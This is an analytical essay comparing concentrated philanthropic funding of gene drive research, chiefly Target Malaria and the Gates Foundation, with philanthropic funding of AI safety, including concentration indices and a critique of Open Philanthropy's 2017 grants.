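# Gene drive funding concentration as a precedent for philanthropic influence on AI safety governance

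## What gene drives and AI safety are, and who pays for work on them

Gene drives and artificial intelligence (AI) safety are young fields of research in which a few private donors have paid for much of the work, including part of the expert work on how governments should regulate these technologies. A gene drive is a genetic element, natural or engineered, that passes to more than the usual half of an organism's offspring and so can spread through a wild population. AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing severe harm. The sciences have little in common, but the American grantmaker Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has funded both. Few published works compare the two fields directly, so lessons for AI safety from gene drives are usually inferences, and they hold only as far as the two cases are alike.

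### How a gene drive works

An animal carries two copies of most genes, one from each parent, and passes one at random to each of its young. A new gene carried in only one copy therefore reaches about half of the offspring, and natural selection tends to remove it if it harms its carriers. Gene drives are passed to more than half of the offspring, so they can spread even if they harm their carriers. Several exist in nature, and biologists had studied them for decades when the genome editing tool CRISPR/Cas9 opened the way to building them in the laboratory in 2012. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, recount this history in their expert report *Gene Drives on the Horizon* (2016).

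The tool has two parts, an enzyme (Cas9) that cuts DNA and a short guide molecule that directs the enzyme to a chosen sequence. In *A CRISPR-Cas9 Gene Drive System Targeting Female Reproduction* (2015), Hammond, Galizi and colleagues inserted the genes for both parts into the sequence that the guide targets in *Anopheles gambiae*, the main mosquito carrier of malaria. In a mosquito with one modified and one ordinary chromosome, the enzyme cuts the ordinary one in the cells that produce eggs and sperm. The cell then repairs the break using the modified chromosome as a template, which copies the drive onto the ordinary one. Between 91% and 99.6% of the offspring inherited the drive. Open Philanthropy's *Target Malaria* (2017), the grantmaker's page explaining its support for this research, gives the figure as "over 99%", which is the top of the range.

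A later, more successful drive, described by Kyrou, Hammond and colleagues (2018) in *A CRISPR–Cas9 gene drive targeting doublesex causes complete population suppression*, targeted a gene that female mosquitoes need to develop normally. Females with two copies of the drive could neither bite nor lay eggs, while males bred normally and kept spreading it. Male carriers passed the drive to 95.9% of their offspring and female carriers to 99.4%. The team stocked two cages with 600 mosquitoes each, a quarter of them carriers. One population stopped producing eggs in the eighth generation and the other in the twelfth. In a follow-up experiment, described in *Gene-drive suppression of mosquito populations in large cages*, the drive wiped out caged populations living in more natural conditions within a year.

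Drives can also fail when the cell repairs the cut imperfectly, leaving an altered sequence that the guide no longer matches. If the altered gene still works, its carriers outbreed the rest. Such resistant variants appeared in the second generation with one of the 2015 drives and eventually stopped its spread. Kyrou and colleagues found none in their cages, though they declined to call the new drive resistance-proof.

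A gene drive can spread from a small start if f(1 + P) > 1, where P is the probability that a cut ends in a copied drive and f is the reproductive success of carriers relative to ordinary animals (Noble, Adlam and colleagues, 2018, *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive*). A carrier with one copy passes the drive to (1 + P)/2 of its young instead of 1/2, so while the drive is rare, the number of copies grows each generation by a factor of f(1 + P). If P is 0.9, the drive can spread even when it nearly halves its carriers' reproductive success, as long as f stays above about 0.53.

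The same team simulated five small populations with occasional migration between them and released 15 modified animals into one. With an average of just one migrant every two generations, a moderately efficient drive was almost certain to spread to another population. The model covers drives that alter a species. The team notes that a drive that suppresses a population might die out before it reaches the next one.

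The National Academies wrote that a released gene drive "knows no political boundaries". Target Malaria, a research consortium led from Imperial College London, develops gene drive mosquitoes against malaria in Africa. Charles Mugoya, who handles regulation for the consortium, said in The Star's *Create legal path for gene drive mosquitoes, experts say* (2025) that such mosquitoes will not stay in one region, "because they move". No one can recall them after release. Biologists have proposed a second drive to overwrite a first one that goes wrong, but the National Academies warned that it might have side effects and might not restore the ecosystem.

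Some gene drive designs die out unless people keep releasing more insects. *A male-drive female-sterile system for the self-limited control of the malaria mosquito* (Strampelli, Willis and colleagues, 2025) reports cage tests of one. Such designs give up some of the appeal of drives meant to persist indefinitely, which are the most advanced and probably the most cost-effective, according to *Considerations for Postrelease Environmental Safety Monitoring of Gene Drive-Modified Mosquitoes* (Abram, Bouyer and colleagues, 2026). Nobody has yet released a gene drive mosquito into the wild. The Target Malaria consortium hopes to run field trials in an African country by 2030, according to its *Common questions about gene drive* (2026).

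### AI safety research and governance

Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, describe AI safety as the study, practice and governance of AI systems to keep them aligned with human goals and prevent them from posing an unacceptable threat to human flourishing. Technical researchers work on robustness (whether a system still behaves well in unfamiliar conditions), interpretability (whether people can find out why it produced a given output) and security. AI safety governance consists of the rules, standards, evaluations and institutions meant to limit severe harm from advanced AI, and the research and advocacy that shape them. Examples include independent audits and export controls.

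AI ethics, a neighbouring field, deals more with discrimination, transparency and the distribution of power. The two fields overlap, and many people work in both, but AI safety gives more weight to catastrophic risks, including human extinction, which critics regard as speculative.

Private donors have funded AI safety from the start. Campos and Schiff trace the field to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 to speed up the arrival of human-level AI, and in 2005 it turned to the dangers. Its lead donor, Peter Thiel, later became the first investor in the AI company DeepMind, after Yudkowsky introduced him to its founders, so the same person was an early funder of both AI safety and AI development. Campos and Schiff call the AI safety movement elite-led, unlike mass movements such as the climate movement, and report a complaint that it is a "near-monoculture".

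### The funders

Adegoke (2025) reported in *Burkina Faso shuts down Gates-backed malaria research hub* that the Gates Foundation, a dominant donor in global health, has supplied most of Target Malaria's money since the project began in 2005. Open Philanthropy also became a funder of the project in 2017. Two US government agencies, DARPA (defence research) and the National Institutes of Health (biomedical research), also pay for gene drive work.

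These funders have also paid for advice on governing the technology. The NIH and its partner charity, the Foundation for the NIH, commissioned the National Academies' 2016 report, with support from DARPA and the Gates Foundation. The committee found too little evidence to justify a release, but it endorsed further laboratory research and tightly controlled field trials, which the funders presumably welcomed. Its recommendations include funders, along with research institutions and regulators, among the "governing authorities" that should decide how the public takes part. On that reading, a foundation helps to govern gene drives because it pays for them, though no election or statute gives it that role.

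Coefficient Giving is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. According to *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), it began in 2011 as GiveWell Labs, and most of its giving comes from the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Most of that money comes through their foundation, Good Ventures. The Survival and Flourishing Fund mainly distributes the wealth of Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI and also makes grants. The OpenAI Foundation is the non-profit that controls the company OpenAI and owns a large stake in it.

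Governments also pay for AI safety work, chiefly through the AI safety institutes of the United States, Britain and several other countries. Alexander Berger, who runs the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, told Smith that these institutes have had trouble keeping staff and that some of the field's research organisations "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". Berger has an interest in making both claims, but he is also the person best placed to know whether the second is true.

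### Legitimacy and capture

A decision or an institution is legitimate when the people it affects have reason to accept it. That reason may be consent, a fair procedure or good results. For a mosquito release, consent would mean that the people living nearby agreed, a fair procedure would mean that a regulator heard the evidence and was free to say no, and good results would mean fewer children dying of malaria.

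Any of these can be present without the others. The case from results is strong. Abram and colleagues cite 610,000 malaria deaths in 2024, 95% of them in the World Health Organization's African region. Consent is harder because a household cannot refuse a mosquito the way it can refuse a bed net. The village or the state decides instead, and the National Academies observed that differences in power may keep some people from taking part in that decision at all.

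Berger's defense of philanthropy has little to do with consent. He told Smith that its proper role is to back causes that have a strong ethical argument but neither a majority of voters nor a market behind them. That is a good argument for funding bed nets, but a weaker one for paying to shape rules that bind everybody, because there the lack of majority support is the point at issue.

Capture is a narrower charge, and it comes in several forms.

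- Agenda capture occurs when a funder's preferences decide which questions researchers study and which they leave alone. If a soft-drink maker pays for most research on obesity and prefers studies of exercise, science will learn a great deal about exercise and not much about sugar.
- Regulatory capture occurs when a rule-maker comes to serve the interest of a party that it should regulate or hear impartially. An aviation authority that lets a manufacturer's engineers certify their own aircraft, and then defends the certificate against all comers, has gone this way.
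- Epistemic capture occurs when experts' judgements, or their willingness to state them, come to depend on a funder. A pharmacologist who doubts a drug's safety data, and leaves the doubt out of her paper because the maker pays for her laboratory, is an example.

None of this requires bribery or lying, and a large grant is not in itself capture. A list of grants can show that an agenda is lopsided. Showing regulatory capture requires evidence that the rule-maker was swayed, and therefore some knowledge of what it would have decided otherwise. Epistemic capture is the hardest to establish because much of it consists of things people did not say.

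### What a precedent can show

A single past case can show that a mechanism exists and how it worked, but not how often it operates or that it will operate again. Biologists treat their own experiments this way. Kyrou and colleagues used a gene drive to collapse two caged mosquito populations, which proved that a drive can eliminate mosquitoes. They did not conclude that a wild population would collapse, because predators and competition for food might weaken mosquitoes carrying the drive.

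A good precedent for AI safety therefore needs a record of what happened and how, and the conditions that made it possible must also be present in AI safety. If a foundation got its way because a laboratory had no other source of income, that case would be weak evidence about an institute with five donors, even if the two seemed similar. Cases revealed by a leak or a scandal need extra care, because quieter ones leave fewer records.

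Four features decide most of these comparisons: who builds the technology, who profits from it, who bears the risk and who can refuse.

Research institutions build gene drives with grant money. Target Malaria brought together 14 such institutions in 2017, three of them in malaria-endemic countries. Companies build the most advanced AI with investors' money. A gene drive donor therefore pays for the technology and part of the debate about it, while an AI safety donor mostly pays people to study and criticise what others build. There are exceptions, most obviously OpenAI, which took a grant from Open Philanthropy when it was still a non-profit.

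The fields also differ in their potential for profit. Target Malaria is a not-for-profit, and a mosquito that spreads by itself would make a poor product because one sale might serve a whole region. AI companies hope to earn enormous sums, and some of the money for AI safety, most clearly the OpenAI Foundation's, comes from stakes in those companies.

The people who live around a release site would bear the ecological risk of a gene drive and get most of the benefit, while donors in California would experience neither. If the AI safety field's worst scenarios are right, its donors are exposed along with everyone else. That gives them a reason to be careful, but it doesn't give them the authority to decide for others.

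Gene drives have clearer rules on refusal than AI does. The Cartagena Protocol requires member countries to assess the risks of modified organisms before release. It is attached to the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), the UN treaty under which states negotiate on gene drives. Target Malaria accepts that any release needs regulatory approval. A state can also stop the research. Burkina Faso's military government closed the consortium's operation there in August 2025, after a campaign by anti-Western activists. Adegoke noted that the government gave no reasons at first. According to UA.News' *African countries seek control over gene drive decisions*, it later cited biosafety, limited impact and scientific sovereignty. A military government's refusal may not amount to a refusal by its people.

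A neighbouring country has no such power once the insects spread. *Taking stock*, a review of the principles that sponsors and supporters of gene drive research agreed to in 2017, found no settled answer on whether regional or international bodies should oversee some releases. Governments have even less power over AI. They can restrict the sale or use of a system at home, but most countries have no company that trains the most advanced models, so they cannot require a licence before a system is built.

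## How concentrated the funding is in each field

Gene drive research and AI safety each have one dominant private donor, but that donor's share depends on how the field is defined. Funding records are better for gene drives, where Target Malaria has published its income by donor and one scholar has mapped the whole field. For AI safety, the largest grantmaker's latest totals combine grants for AI with grants for malaria nets, lead poisoning and many other causes.

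### A map of gene drive research

*The organizational structure of global gene drive research* (Rabitz, 2024) gives what Rabitz describes as the first systematic account of how the field is organised. It applies social network analysis to data on co-authorship and research funding. This method links two organisations when they have a connection, such as a jointly written paper. The more links an organisation has, the more central it is to the field.

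The co-authorship data showed little variety in the field's organisations or their locations. Elite American organisations dominate, and those from developing countries are marginal or absent. The funding analysis, which Rabitz calls preliminary, pointed to two large flows, one from the Gates Foundation to Imperial College London and the other from the NIH to a range of American research universities. Rabitz says these flows together make up an "overwhelming share" of the world's gene drive research money. That share combines both flows, so it doesn't show that the Gates Foundation alone pays for most of the field.

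He infers from this structure "a considerable legitimacy deficit" in scientific collaboration on gene drives. The inference is reasonable as a judgment about fair procedure. If African scientists seldom help write the papers, they have less say over which mosquitoes researchers build and which risks they study. But such a map can't show whether a village would consent to a release or whether a release would save lives. It may also understate African work, since people who rear mosquitoes or meet with villagers probably publish less than people who design the drives.

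### The Gates Foundation's share

According to a Target Malaria fact sheet (2023), the consortium was due to receive $173 million between 2005 and 2025. The Gates Foundation accounted for $155.5 million (about 90%) and Open Philanthropy for $17.5 million (about 10%). No other donor appears in the breakdown.

The foundation's own grant records are harder to use, because each grant has a separate page and its description may not mention gene drives. The Gates Foundation's *Imperial College London* (2016) lists $34.9 million over four years for "a sustainable and cost-effective new tool for preventing malaria transmission". The Gates Foundation's *Imperial College London* (2020) lists $4.6 million to design and test gene drives in containment. The Gates Foundation's *Imperial College London* (2025) lists $76.8 million over 53 months to take "mosquito biocontrol" to field trials. Only the description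 of the smallest grant mentions gene drives, so a search for that term would find 4% of the $116.3 million. The other two descriptions fit Target Malaria's work, but neither names the project, so counting them as gene drive money is a judgement.

Counting all of the Gates Foundation's grants to Imperial would overstate its funding for gene drive work there. Imperial is the foundation's largest British grantee and received $338 million between 1997 and 2024, according to *The Gates Foundation’s network diplomacy in European donor countries*, but that total covers grants for every purpose.

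The 2025 grant is about half the total the foundation was due to give Target Malaria over the previous two decades. If the whole grant goes to the consortium and no other donor has added to the totals in the fact sheet, the foundation's share rises from 90% to about 93%.

Intermediaries also complicate the count, because some of the money Imperial receives goes on to other institutions. According to Target Malaria's fact sheet, the project's two donors support more than ten institutions and over 180 experts on three continents. Counting only the first recipients therefore makes funding look more concentrated among recipients than it is, although it still shows the concentration among donors accurately.

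Other intermediaries can hide the donor. In a table of gene drive insect projects, EcoNexus (2023), a research group, lists the funder of one Imperial project as the Gates Foundation "via NIH". An analyst who recorded only the NIH would attribute the Gates Foundation's money to the US government. The Gates Foundation also gave $23.06 million to the Foundation for the NIH for work between 2019 and 2024, according to MESA, which tracks malaria research. That grant paid for advice to regulators and policymakers, training and support for independent risk assessment. A count limited to laboratory science would omit it, though it matters more than most laboratory grants for understanding who influences the rules.

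*Taking stock* notes that sixteen organisations identified themselves in 2017 as sponsors and supporters of gene drive research. The number of supporters does not show how much each one paid, so it can make the funding look less concentrated than it is.

### The disputed military total

In July 2017, DARPA's *Building the Safe Genes Toolkit* announced awards to seven teams. The awards totaled $65 million over four years, according to the trade magazine GEN. Five months later, campaigners put DARPA's spending on gene drives at about $100 million. The two figures count different things, and one is better supported than the other.

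The $65 million is the total awarded under one programme, Safe Genes, and not all of it went to gene drives. According to GEN, some projects worked on gene drives and ways to undo genetic changes, while others worked on gene editing treatments in mammals. Scientific American's *U.S. Defense Agencies Grapple with Gene Drives* reported that most of the money was for gene drives. Gizmodo's *Why DARPA Is Investing Big in Gene Drives* reported that five of the seven teams were working directly on safety and security measures for gene drives.

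The programme's rules also make it hard to separate money for building drives from money for restraining them. Teams that worked on gene drives had to develop controls, plus either inhibitors or ways to reverse a drive's effects, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Military Preps for Gene Drives Run Amok*. Some awards were also maximum amounts. *UC San Diego Researchers Join $14.9 Million Fight Against Disease-transmitting Mosquitoes* (Aguilera, 2017) reported that a mosquito team that included the University of California San Diego would receive "up to" $14.9 million, nearly a quarter of the programme's funding.

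The larger figure came from emails that campaigners obtained through open-records requests. The ETC Group, a Canadian organisation that monitors new technologies, publicised the emails, and The Guardian then reported that DARPA was investing $100 million (Eaves, 2017, *DARPA invests $100 million in gene-altering technology*). The text of Friends of the Earth's *Military Revealed as Top Funder of Gene Drives* is more cautious than its headline, stating that DARPA had "reported" funding of about $100 million, $35 million more than previously known, and would be the largest single funder "if confirmed".

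DARPA denied this. According to Gizmodo, the agency said the ETC Group had relied on a comment made at a launch event for the programme and had misread it. The lower figure is better supported because it rests on a list of awards rather than a remark, though DARPA may have spent money on gene drives outside Safe Genes, which the $65 million would not include. In a later publication, the ETC Group described the agency's total as disputed and the Gates Foundation as either the largest or the second-largest funder.

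Scientific American also reported that DARPA spent about $100 million on all synthetic biology in 2014. Because that figure isn't limited to gene drives, it can't be added to the Safe Genes money and doesn't confirm the campaigners' claim.

The choice of period affects the ranking of funders more than the missing $35 million does. Over the two decades to 2025, the Gates Foundation's $155.5 million for Target Malaria exceeds even the higher estimate for DARPA. The order may have been different in the years just after 2017. DARPA's Safe Genes program provided about $16 million a year, some of it for treatments, while the foundation's 2016 grant to Imperial provided just under $9 million a year. The comparison is rough because the foundation also had other grants, but either funder could truthfully have been called the largest.

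### Money for AI safety

Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz began funding AI safety in 2015, Tuna recalled in *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview by Stanford University's centre on philanthropy (Stanford PACS). By 2023 Open Philanthropy had granted about $330 million to AI safety, or roughly $40 million a year. These figures are now historical, so dividing them by a current estimate of the field's size would be a mistake.

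Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, up more than 50% from the year before, according to Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*. The letter does not break the total down by cause. It sets a goal of significant further growth in 2026 for the organisation as a whole.

Using the billion as a proxy for AI spending would badly inflate the share. A grant for malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of Congo from the charity evaluator GiveWell included $212.2 million of Coefficient Giving's money, according to GiveWell's *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”*. That contribution is nearly two-thirds of what Open Philanthropy had granted for AI safety in total up to 2023.

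According to Berger's announcement, over $200 million of the 2025 total came from donors other than Good Ventures, more than twice as much as the year before. Good Ventures therefore still supplied about four-fifths of the total. Its share of AI funding alone could be higher or lower. The two multi-donor funds that Tuna mentioned are for lead exposure and economic growth, so the outside money may be going mostly to causes other than AI.

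Even a precise figure for AI would depend on what counts as AI safety. Tuna described three aims for Coefficient Giving's work on it. The organisation funds efforts to find out what advanced systems can do, including journalism and tests for dangerous capabilities, technical and policy safeguards, including think tanks, and training for careers in the field. A count of research grants would omit much of this, while a count of everything that makes AI safer would have to include the safety teams inside AI companies and the government AI safety institutes. Those teams and institutes could have far larger budgets than the philanthropic funders, and an independent research group could still have nowhere else to apply.

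Good Ventures has no staff. Tuna and Moskovitz work with Coefficient Giving, which they helped to found and Tuna chairs, and its specialist grantmakers assess what to support. Tuna told the Stanford interviewer that the organisation hires grantmakers with deep expertise and trusts their judgement. She trusted their judgement on AI safety before she was fully persuaded herself, and said that for years she did not feel her colleagues' urgency. This arrangement limits the influence of the donors' personal tastes, but it also lets a handful of specialists shape how a large fortune is spent in a field where it is the main source of philanthropic money.

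### Putting a number on concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared percentage shares. The index ranges from close to zero, when thousands of people each give a little, to 10,000 (100²), when one donor supplies all the money. Squaring gives large shares much more weight than small ones, so a donor with 60% of the money adds 3,600 to the index, while six donors with 10% each together add 600.

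Suppose that four donors pay for all independent work on AI safety, with shares of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%. These shares are invented. The index is then

60² + 20² + 10² + 10² = 3,600 + 400 + 100 + 100 = 4,200.

If three AI companies are added, each spending as much on safety as all the donors together, the total becomes four times as large. Each company then has a 25% share, and the donors' shares fall to 15%, 5%, 2.5% and 2.5%. The companies contribute 3 × 625 = 1,875 to the index and the donors contribute 262.5. The index therefore falls by almost half, to about 2,138, although the largest donor still gives the same amount to the same people.

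Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized donors that would produce the same index. For the four invented donors, that number is 2.4. Including the companies raises it to 4.7.

The table applies the same arithmetic to actual gene drive funding. It starts with Target Malaria's two donors, then adds DARPA's Safe Genes programme, once at the announced total and once at the campaigners' total. Because it leaves out the NIH and several smaller funders and combines spending from different periods, it illustrates the method but does not measure how concentrated the field's funding is.

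| What is counted | Largest share | Index | Equivalent number of equal donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target Malaria's income, 2005–2025 | Gates Foundation, 90% | 8,180 | 1.2 |
| The same, plus DARPA at $65 million | Gates Foundation, 65% | 5,070 | 2.0 |
| The same, plus DARPA at $100 million | Gates Foundation, 57% | 4,630 | 2.2 |
| AI safety, four invented donors | One donor, 60% | 4,200 | 2.4 |
| AI safety, the same donors plus three companies | Each company, 25% | 2,138 | 4.7 |

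Including DARPA in the total used to calculate each funder's share lowers the gene drive index by more than 3,000 points. The disagreement over how much DARPA spent changes the index by only about 440 points.

The right denominator depends on the question. A count of who pays for research on making AI systems reliable should include the companies, because they do a great deal of it, but a count of who could pay for a critical study of those companies should probably leave them out. Government money belongs in the total only if the organisations in question can apply for it.

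In 2017, Kevin Esvelt, a gene drive researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, defended taking DARPA money for work on limiting the spread of gene drives by saying that "no one else is offering us large amounts of money". According to Scientific American, the Gates Foundation and the Tata Trusts, an Indian charity, had spent tens of millions of dollars on gene drives, but on particular projects and institutions. The field therefore had several funders, but by Esvelt's account only one was offering him large amounts. He had a reason to put it strongly, since he was defending his use of military funding, but the magazine's description of the other funders supports his account.

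### Donors who move together

The index treats every donor as independent. If two donors' funds rise and fall with the same share prices, or if both donors follow the same advice, the index will understate the concentration.

A simple model shows how much difference shared wealth can make. Write h for the index divided by 10,000, so that a sole donor has h = 1. Assume that every funder's budget is equally volatile in proportion to its size, and let r be the correlation between any two budgets, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they move in step. The variance of the field's total income, a measure of how much it swings, is then

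h + r(1 − h)

times what it would be with a sole donor.

If the budgets are uncorrelated, income from the four hypothetical donors has 42% of the variance of income from a sole donor, and adding the three companies cuts this to 21%. If the correlation between budgets (r) is 0.8, the figures are 88% and 84%, so the companies' money barely steadies the field's income even though it nearly halves the concentration index.

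The correlation for AI safety is unknown, but there are reasons to expect it to be well above zero. Moskovitz's fortune and the OpenAI Foundation's both come from technology companies, and a company's safety budget depends partly on what investors think of AI. Berger expects the AI boom to bring "a surge of new philanthropy", some of it probably from people who grow rich when AI companies list their shares. These people would increase the number of donors but do little to protect funding against a fall in technology stocks. The main gene drive funders' budgets are probably less correlated, since there is little reason for a charitable endowment and the American defence budget to shrink in the same year.

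Donors can also share views. Campos and Schiff trace the culture of AI safety philanthropy to transhumanism, which welcomes a "post-human" future, to an online community devoted to improving human reasoning, and to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. Donors who share that background may agree because they have examined the same evidence carefully and reached the right answer. But an applicant whose proposal doesn't fit their way of thinking may have no better chance of funding with three such donors than with one.

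Pooled giving can increase the number of donors while the same staff continue to recommend the grants. Tuna describes Coefficient Giving as shared infrastructure that other donors can use instead of building their own foundations. It offers them research, joint funds and ready-made grant opportunities, so they don't each have to hire and train experts. If the invented donors with 60% and 20% both followed one adviser, an index of decision-makers would treat them as a single 80% share and rise from 4,200 to 6,600, even though ownership of the money had not changed.

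## Two grants of 2017 from one funder, to Target Malaria and to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI and, two months later, a $17.5 million grant to Target Malaria. It published its reasons for both, including what it hoped to gain and what worried it. Both grants did more than fund research. Much of the Target Malaria money went towards getting gene drive technology through regulation, and the OpenAI grant came with a seat on the board.

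### Courses for regulators and staff for the applicant

The Gates Foundation was already giving Target Malaria about $10 million a year to build gene drive mosquitoes. Open Philanthropy thought the project could use more money for work on public acceptance, regulation and planning for a possible release, and estimated that its grant would raise the project's annual income by about half. The grant ran from May 2017 to April 2021, according to MESA's *Gene drives for Malaria control*.

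Some of the money was for practical methods, such as separating male mosquitoes from females cheaply, preserving mosquitoes by freezing, and rearing and transporting enough of them for a release. Much of the rest was for regulatory work. Target Malaria planned courses on gene drives, some lasting three days and others two to three weeks, for regulators and technical experts in Burkina Faso, Mali, Uganda and elsewhere. It also planned to pay its regulatory affairs consultant for nine more days a month, employ a full-time regulatory science officer, and fund a researcher and a technician to run experiments that regulators would probably require. The regulatory staff would help it submit applications promptly, "potentially shortening timelines to testing".

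The grant therefore helped both to educate the regulators and to prepare the applications they would judge. This conflict is hard to avoid with a new technology. Regulators need to understand gene drives to examine them properly, and in 2017 the people who knew most about them were largely the people building them. But an applicant that trains its regulators also chooses which uncertainties to emphasize.

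Open Philanthropy planned to ask, as the work went on, who attended the outreach sessions and what they took away, what share of the trained students went on to roles relevant to the project, and whether the regulatory staff were speeding up the process. Its listed questions did not cover whether regulators had become better at finding faults in an application.

The grant also paid for research into ecological risk. Target Malaria planned to sequence DNA from the guts of animals that eat *Anopheles gambiae*, to find out how much they depend on it. People Open Philanthropy considered well informed had told it they saw no reason to expect ecological harm, but it funded the work because it expected regulators and other concerned people to want answers. A funder with its own doubts might have pressed harder, but evidence that a predator depended on the mosquito would have been just as awkward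 for the project whatever the funder's motive. Open Philanthropy favoured deployment and still paid for research on the risks, though it gave the work to the team that hoped to release the mosquito.

Open Philanthropy stated two reservations: gene drives might prove scientifically harder than expected, and another funder might have paid for the same work. It called the second its main reservation about this particular grant. It did not discuss whether an American foundation should pay a developer to teach African regulators, or whether its involvement might provoke opposition. The page mentions ethics, regulatory approval and the support of affected communities only as conditions the technology must meet before anyone deploys it. Open Philanthropy hoped its money would modestly improve the chance of meeting them.

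Before deciding, Open Philanthropy spoke to Target Malaria, the applicant; the Gates Foundation, Target Malaria's main funder; Kevin Esvelt, an independent-minded gene drive researcher; Stephanie James, director of science at the Foundation for the NIH (FNIH); and several people whom it did not name. FNIH had received money from Open Philanthropy for gene drive work the year before.

### The break-even sum

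In a footnote, Open Philanthropy compared the grant with a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that supplies bed nets. It calculated how much sooner gene drives would have to arrive for the grant to save as many lives as the same money spent on nets. Each day sooner that a technology ends malaria would prevent a day's worth of deaths from the disease.

The cost was the $17.5 million for Target Malaria plus $1.2 million from an earlier grant, or $18.7 million in all. (The footnote gives the recipient of the earlier grant as the CDC Foundation, but the 2016 grant of that size went to the FNIH, so the name looks like a slip.) Open Philanthropy assumed that nets prevent one death for every $7,500. Malaria was killing about 1,700 people a day in sub-Saharan Africa, a figure it divided by ten to allow for delay and the chance of failure. The sum is then

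$18,700,000 ÷ $7,500 ≈ 2,490 deaths prevented by nets

1,700 ÷ 10 = 170 deaths prevented per day gained

2,490 ÷ 170 ≈ 15 days.

A gain of about 15 days would make the grant as good as nets, and a gain of about 150 days would make it ten times as good. Open Philanthropy roughly estimated a gain of a few months.

The tenfold discount combines several factors. Benefits that arrive in a decade or more are worth 25% to 60% less than benefits today, on the assumptions in the footnote. Bed nets might cut malaria deaths by nearly half in the meantime. Gene drives might also fail, another team might develop them first, or regulators and the public might refuse them. Open Philanthropy did not divide the discount among these factors. But if the delay and the fall in deaths together leave between 20% and 37% of the original benefit, a tenfold discount implies a chance of roughly 27% to 50% that everything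 else goes well.

That may be optimistic, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it much. The number of days needed is about 1.5 times the discount, so a discount of 60 instead of 10 would raise the number to about three months, which is still within Open Philanthropy's estimate of the gain. Given its assumptions, the grant was a reasonable bet. The stronger objections are about what the calculation leaves out.

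The sum has no entry for harm, so a release that damaged an ecosystem would count as zero, the same as a release that never happened. It also counts time spent on a decision only as lives lost. If a regulator takes another month to examine the evidence, the loss is 30 days at 170 lives a day, or about 5,100 lives. Delay can lead to deaths, and opponents of gene drives should have to address that number. But the sum leaves out the chance that the extra month would uncover a mistake or give a village time to make up its mind.

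The calculation includes consent only as part of the probability of success, so a refusal counts as a risk to the investment. It doesn't distinguish a community that agrees after hearing the evidence from one that goes along because the state has already decided. It also gives equal value to deaths prevented by bed nets, which a family can refuse, and deaths prevented by modified mosquitoes, which it can't.

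Another omission is Open Philanthropy's own main reservation, that another donor might have made the same grant. If another donor would have done so two weeks later, Open Philanthropy's money brought the work forward by about two weeks, which is close to the break-even point. The other donor would then have had that money left for something else, so the full effect depends on how well it was spent.

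Some omissions made the grant look less valuable. Open Philanthropy pointed out that its estimate ignored the money health services would save if malaria disappeared. Each day has also turned out to be more valuable than Open Philanthropy assumed, because malaria deaths have not halved. It used an estimate of 627,000 deaths in sub-Saharan Africa in 2015, and the World Health Organization (WHO) figure for 2024 is almost as high, though it comes from a different method. But the timetable has slipped. In 2017 Open Philanthropy expected a release in about ten years, whereas Target Malaria now hopes to start field trials by 2030.

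### An expert group to recommend a path to field tests

The 2016 grant was smaller, $1,228,845, but it concerned the rules directly. It paid the FNIH to convene about twenty experts to recommend how to test gene drive mosquitoes in the field. Open Philanthropy hoped that agreement on the requirements would shorten the wait for a release, if the technology proved feasible, safe and ethical. It estimated that relieving two days' worth of malaria would be enough for the grant to do more good than nets. It also saw a smaller benefit if regulators rejected the technology sooner, provided rejection was right, because money and effort could then go elsewhere.

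The risk Open Philanthropy named was that the experts might commit researchers to a slower path than necessary. It was particularly interested in whether testing should include a release of mosquitoes whose modification would die out, and whether the risks this addressed were important enough to justify the extra time. It did not raise the possibility that the group might recommend moving too quickly.

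The group published its recommendations in June 2018 in *Pathway to Deployment of Gene Drive Mosquitoes as a Potential Biocontrol Tool* (James, Collins and colleagues, 2018). It concluded that researchers could test these mosquitoes against malaria safely and ethically, but it set demanding conditions. Because a released drive would be hard to stop, researchers should do extensive safety tests while the mosquitoes were still in strict containment. A mosquito that showed potential for significant harm, compared with wild mosquitoes and existing control methods, should not advance to further testing. Outside assessors should review all the risks before each expansion of testing, and neighbouring countries should have a joint process for authorising large releases.

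The group asked for less monitoring once a mosquito was in general use. It suggested that earlier trials across a range of ecological conditions might justify an exemption from monitoring for broad effects on ecosystems, and that any monitoring of biodiversity should focus on a few species closely linked to the mosquito in the food web. It reasoned that governments would probably deploy the mosquitoes without profits to pay for monitoring, and that it would be hard to tell whether the mosquitoes had caused any change observed. It still thought regulators would probably want some monitoring because the technology was new.

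These recommendations demand outside review before every expansion, which could cause the kind of delay that Open Philanthropy feared. This suggests that the panel was not told to make approval easier. African experts also played a larger part than they do in Rabitz's map of the field, where they are marginal. The twelve core members took part in all the group's work and wrote the recommendations, and five of them worked at African institutions.

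The group did, however, have contact with the developers and their funders. Austin Burt, who leads Target Malaria, and five other researchers at Imperial College London gave the group comments or information. Charles Godfray of Oxford University, a core member, had written papers with Burt on the use of such drives against malaria. Staff from the Gates Foundation and DARPA attended as observers, and an official of Kenya's biosafety regulator took part in some meetings. Judging by their affiliations, none of the participants represented a village near a likely test site or an environmental campaign group.

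That is not enough to show regulatory capture. The group had no power to approve anything, and James and colleagues listed its participants openly, whereas the coordination of experts at the CBD came to light through emails. The funder's influence is clearer in the choice of question. The experts considered whether anyone could develop such mosquitoes appropriately, but people invited to recommend a path to field tests are unlikely to recommend against the tests.

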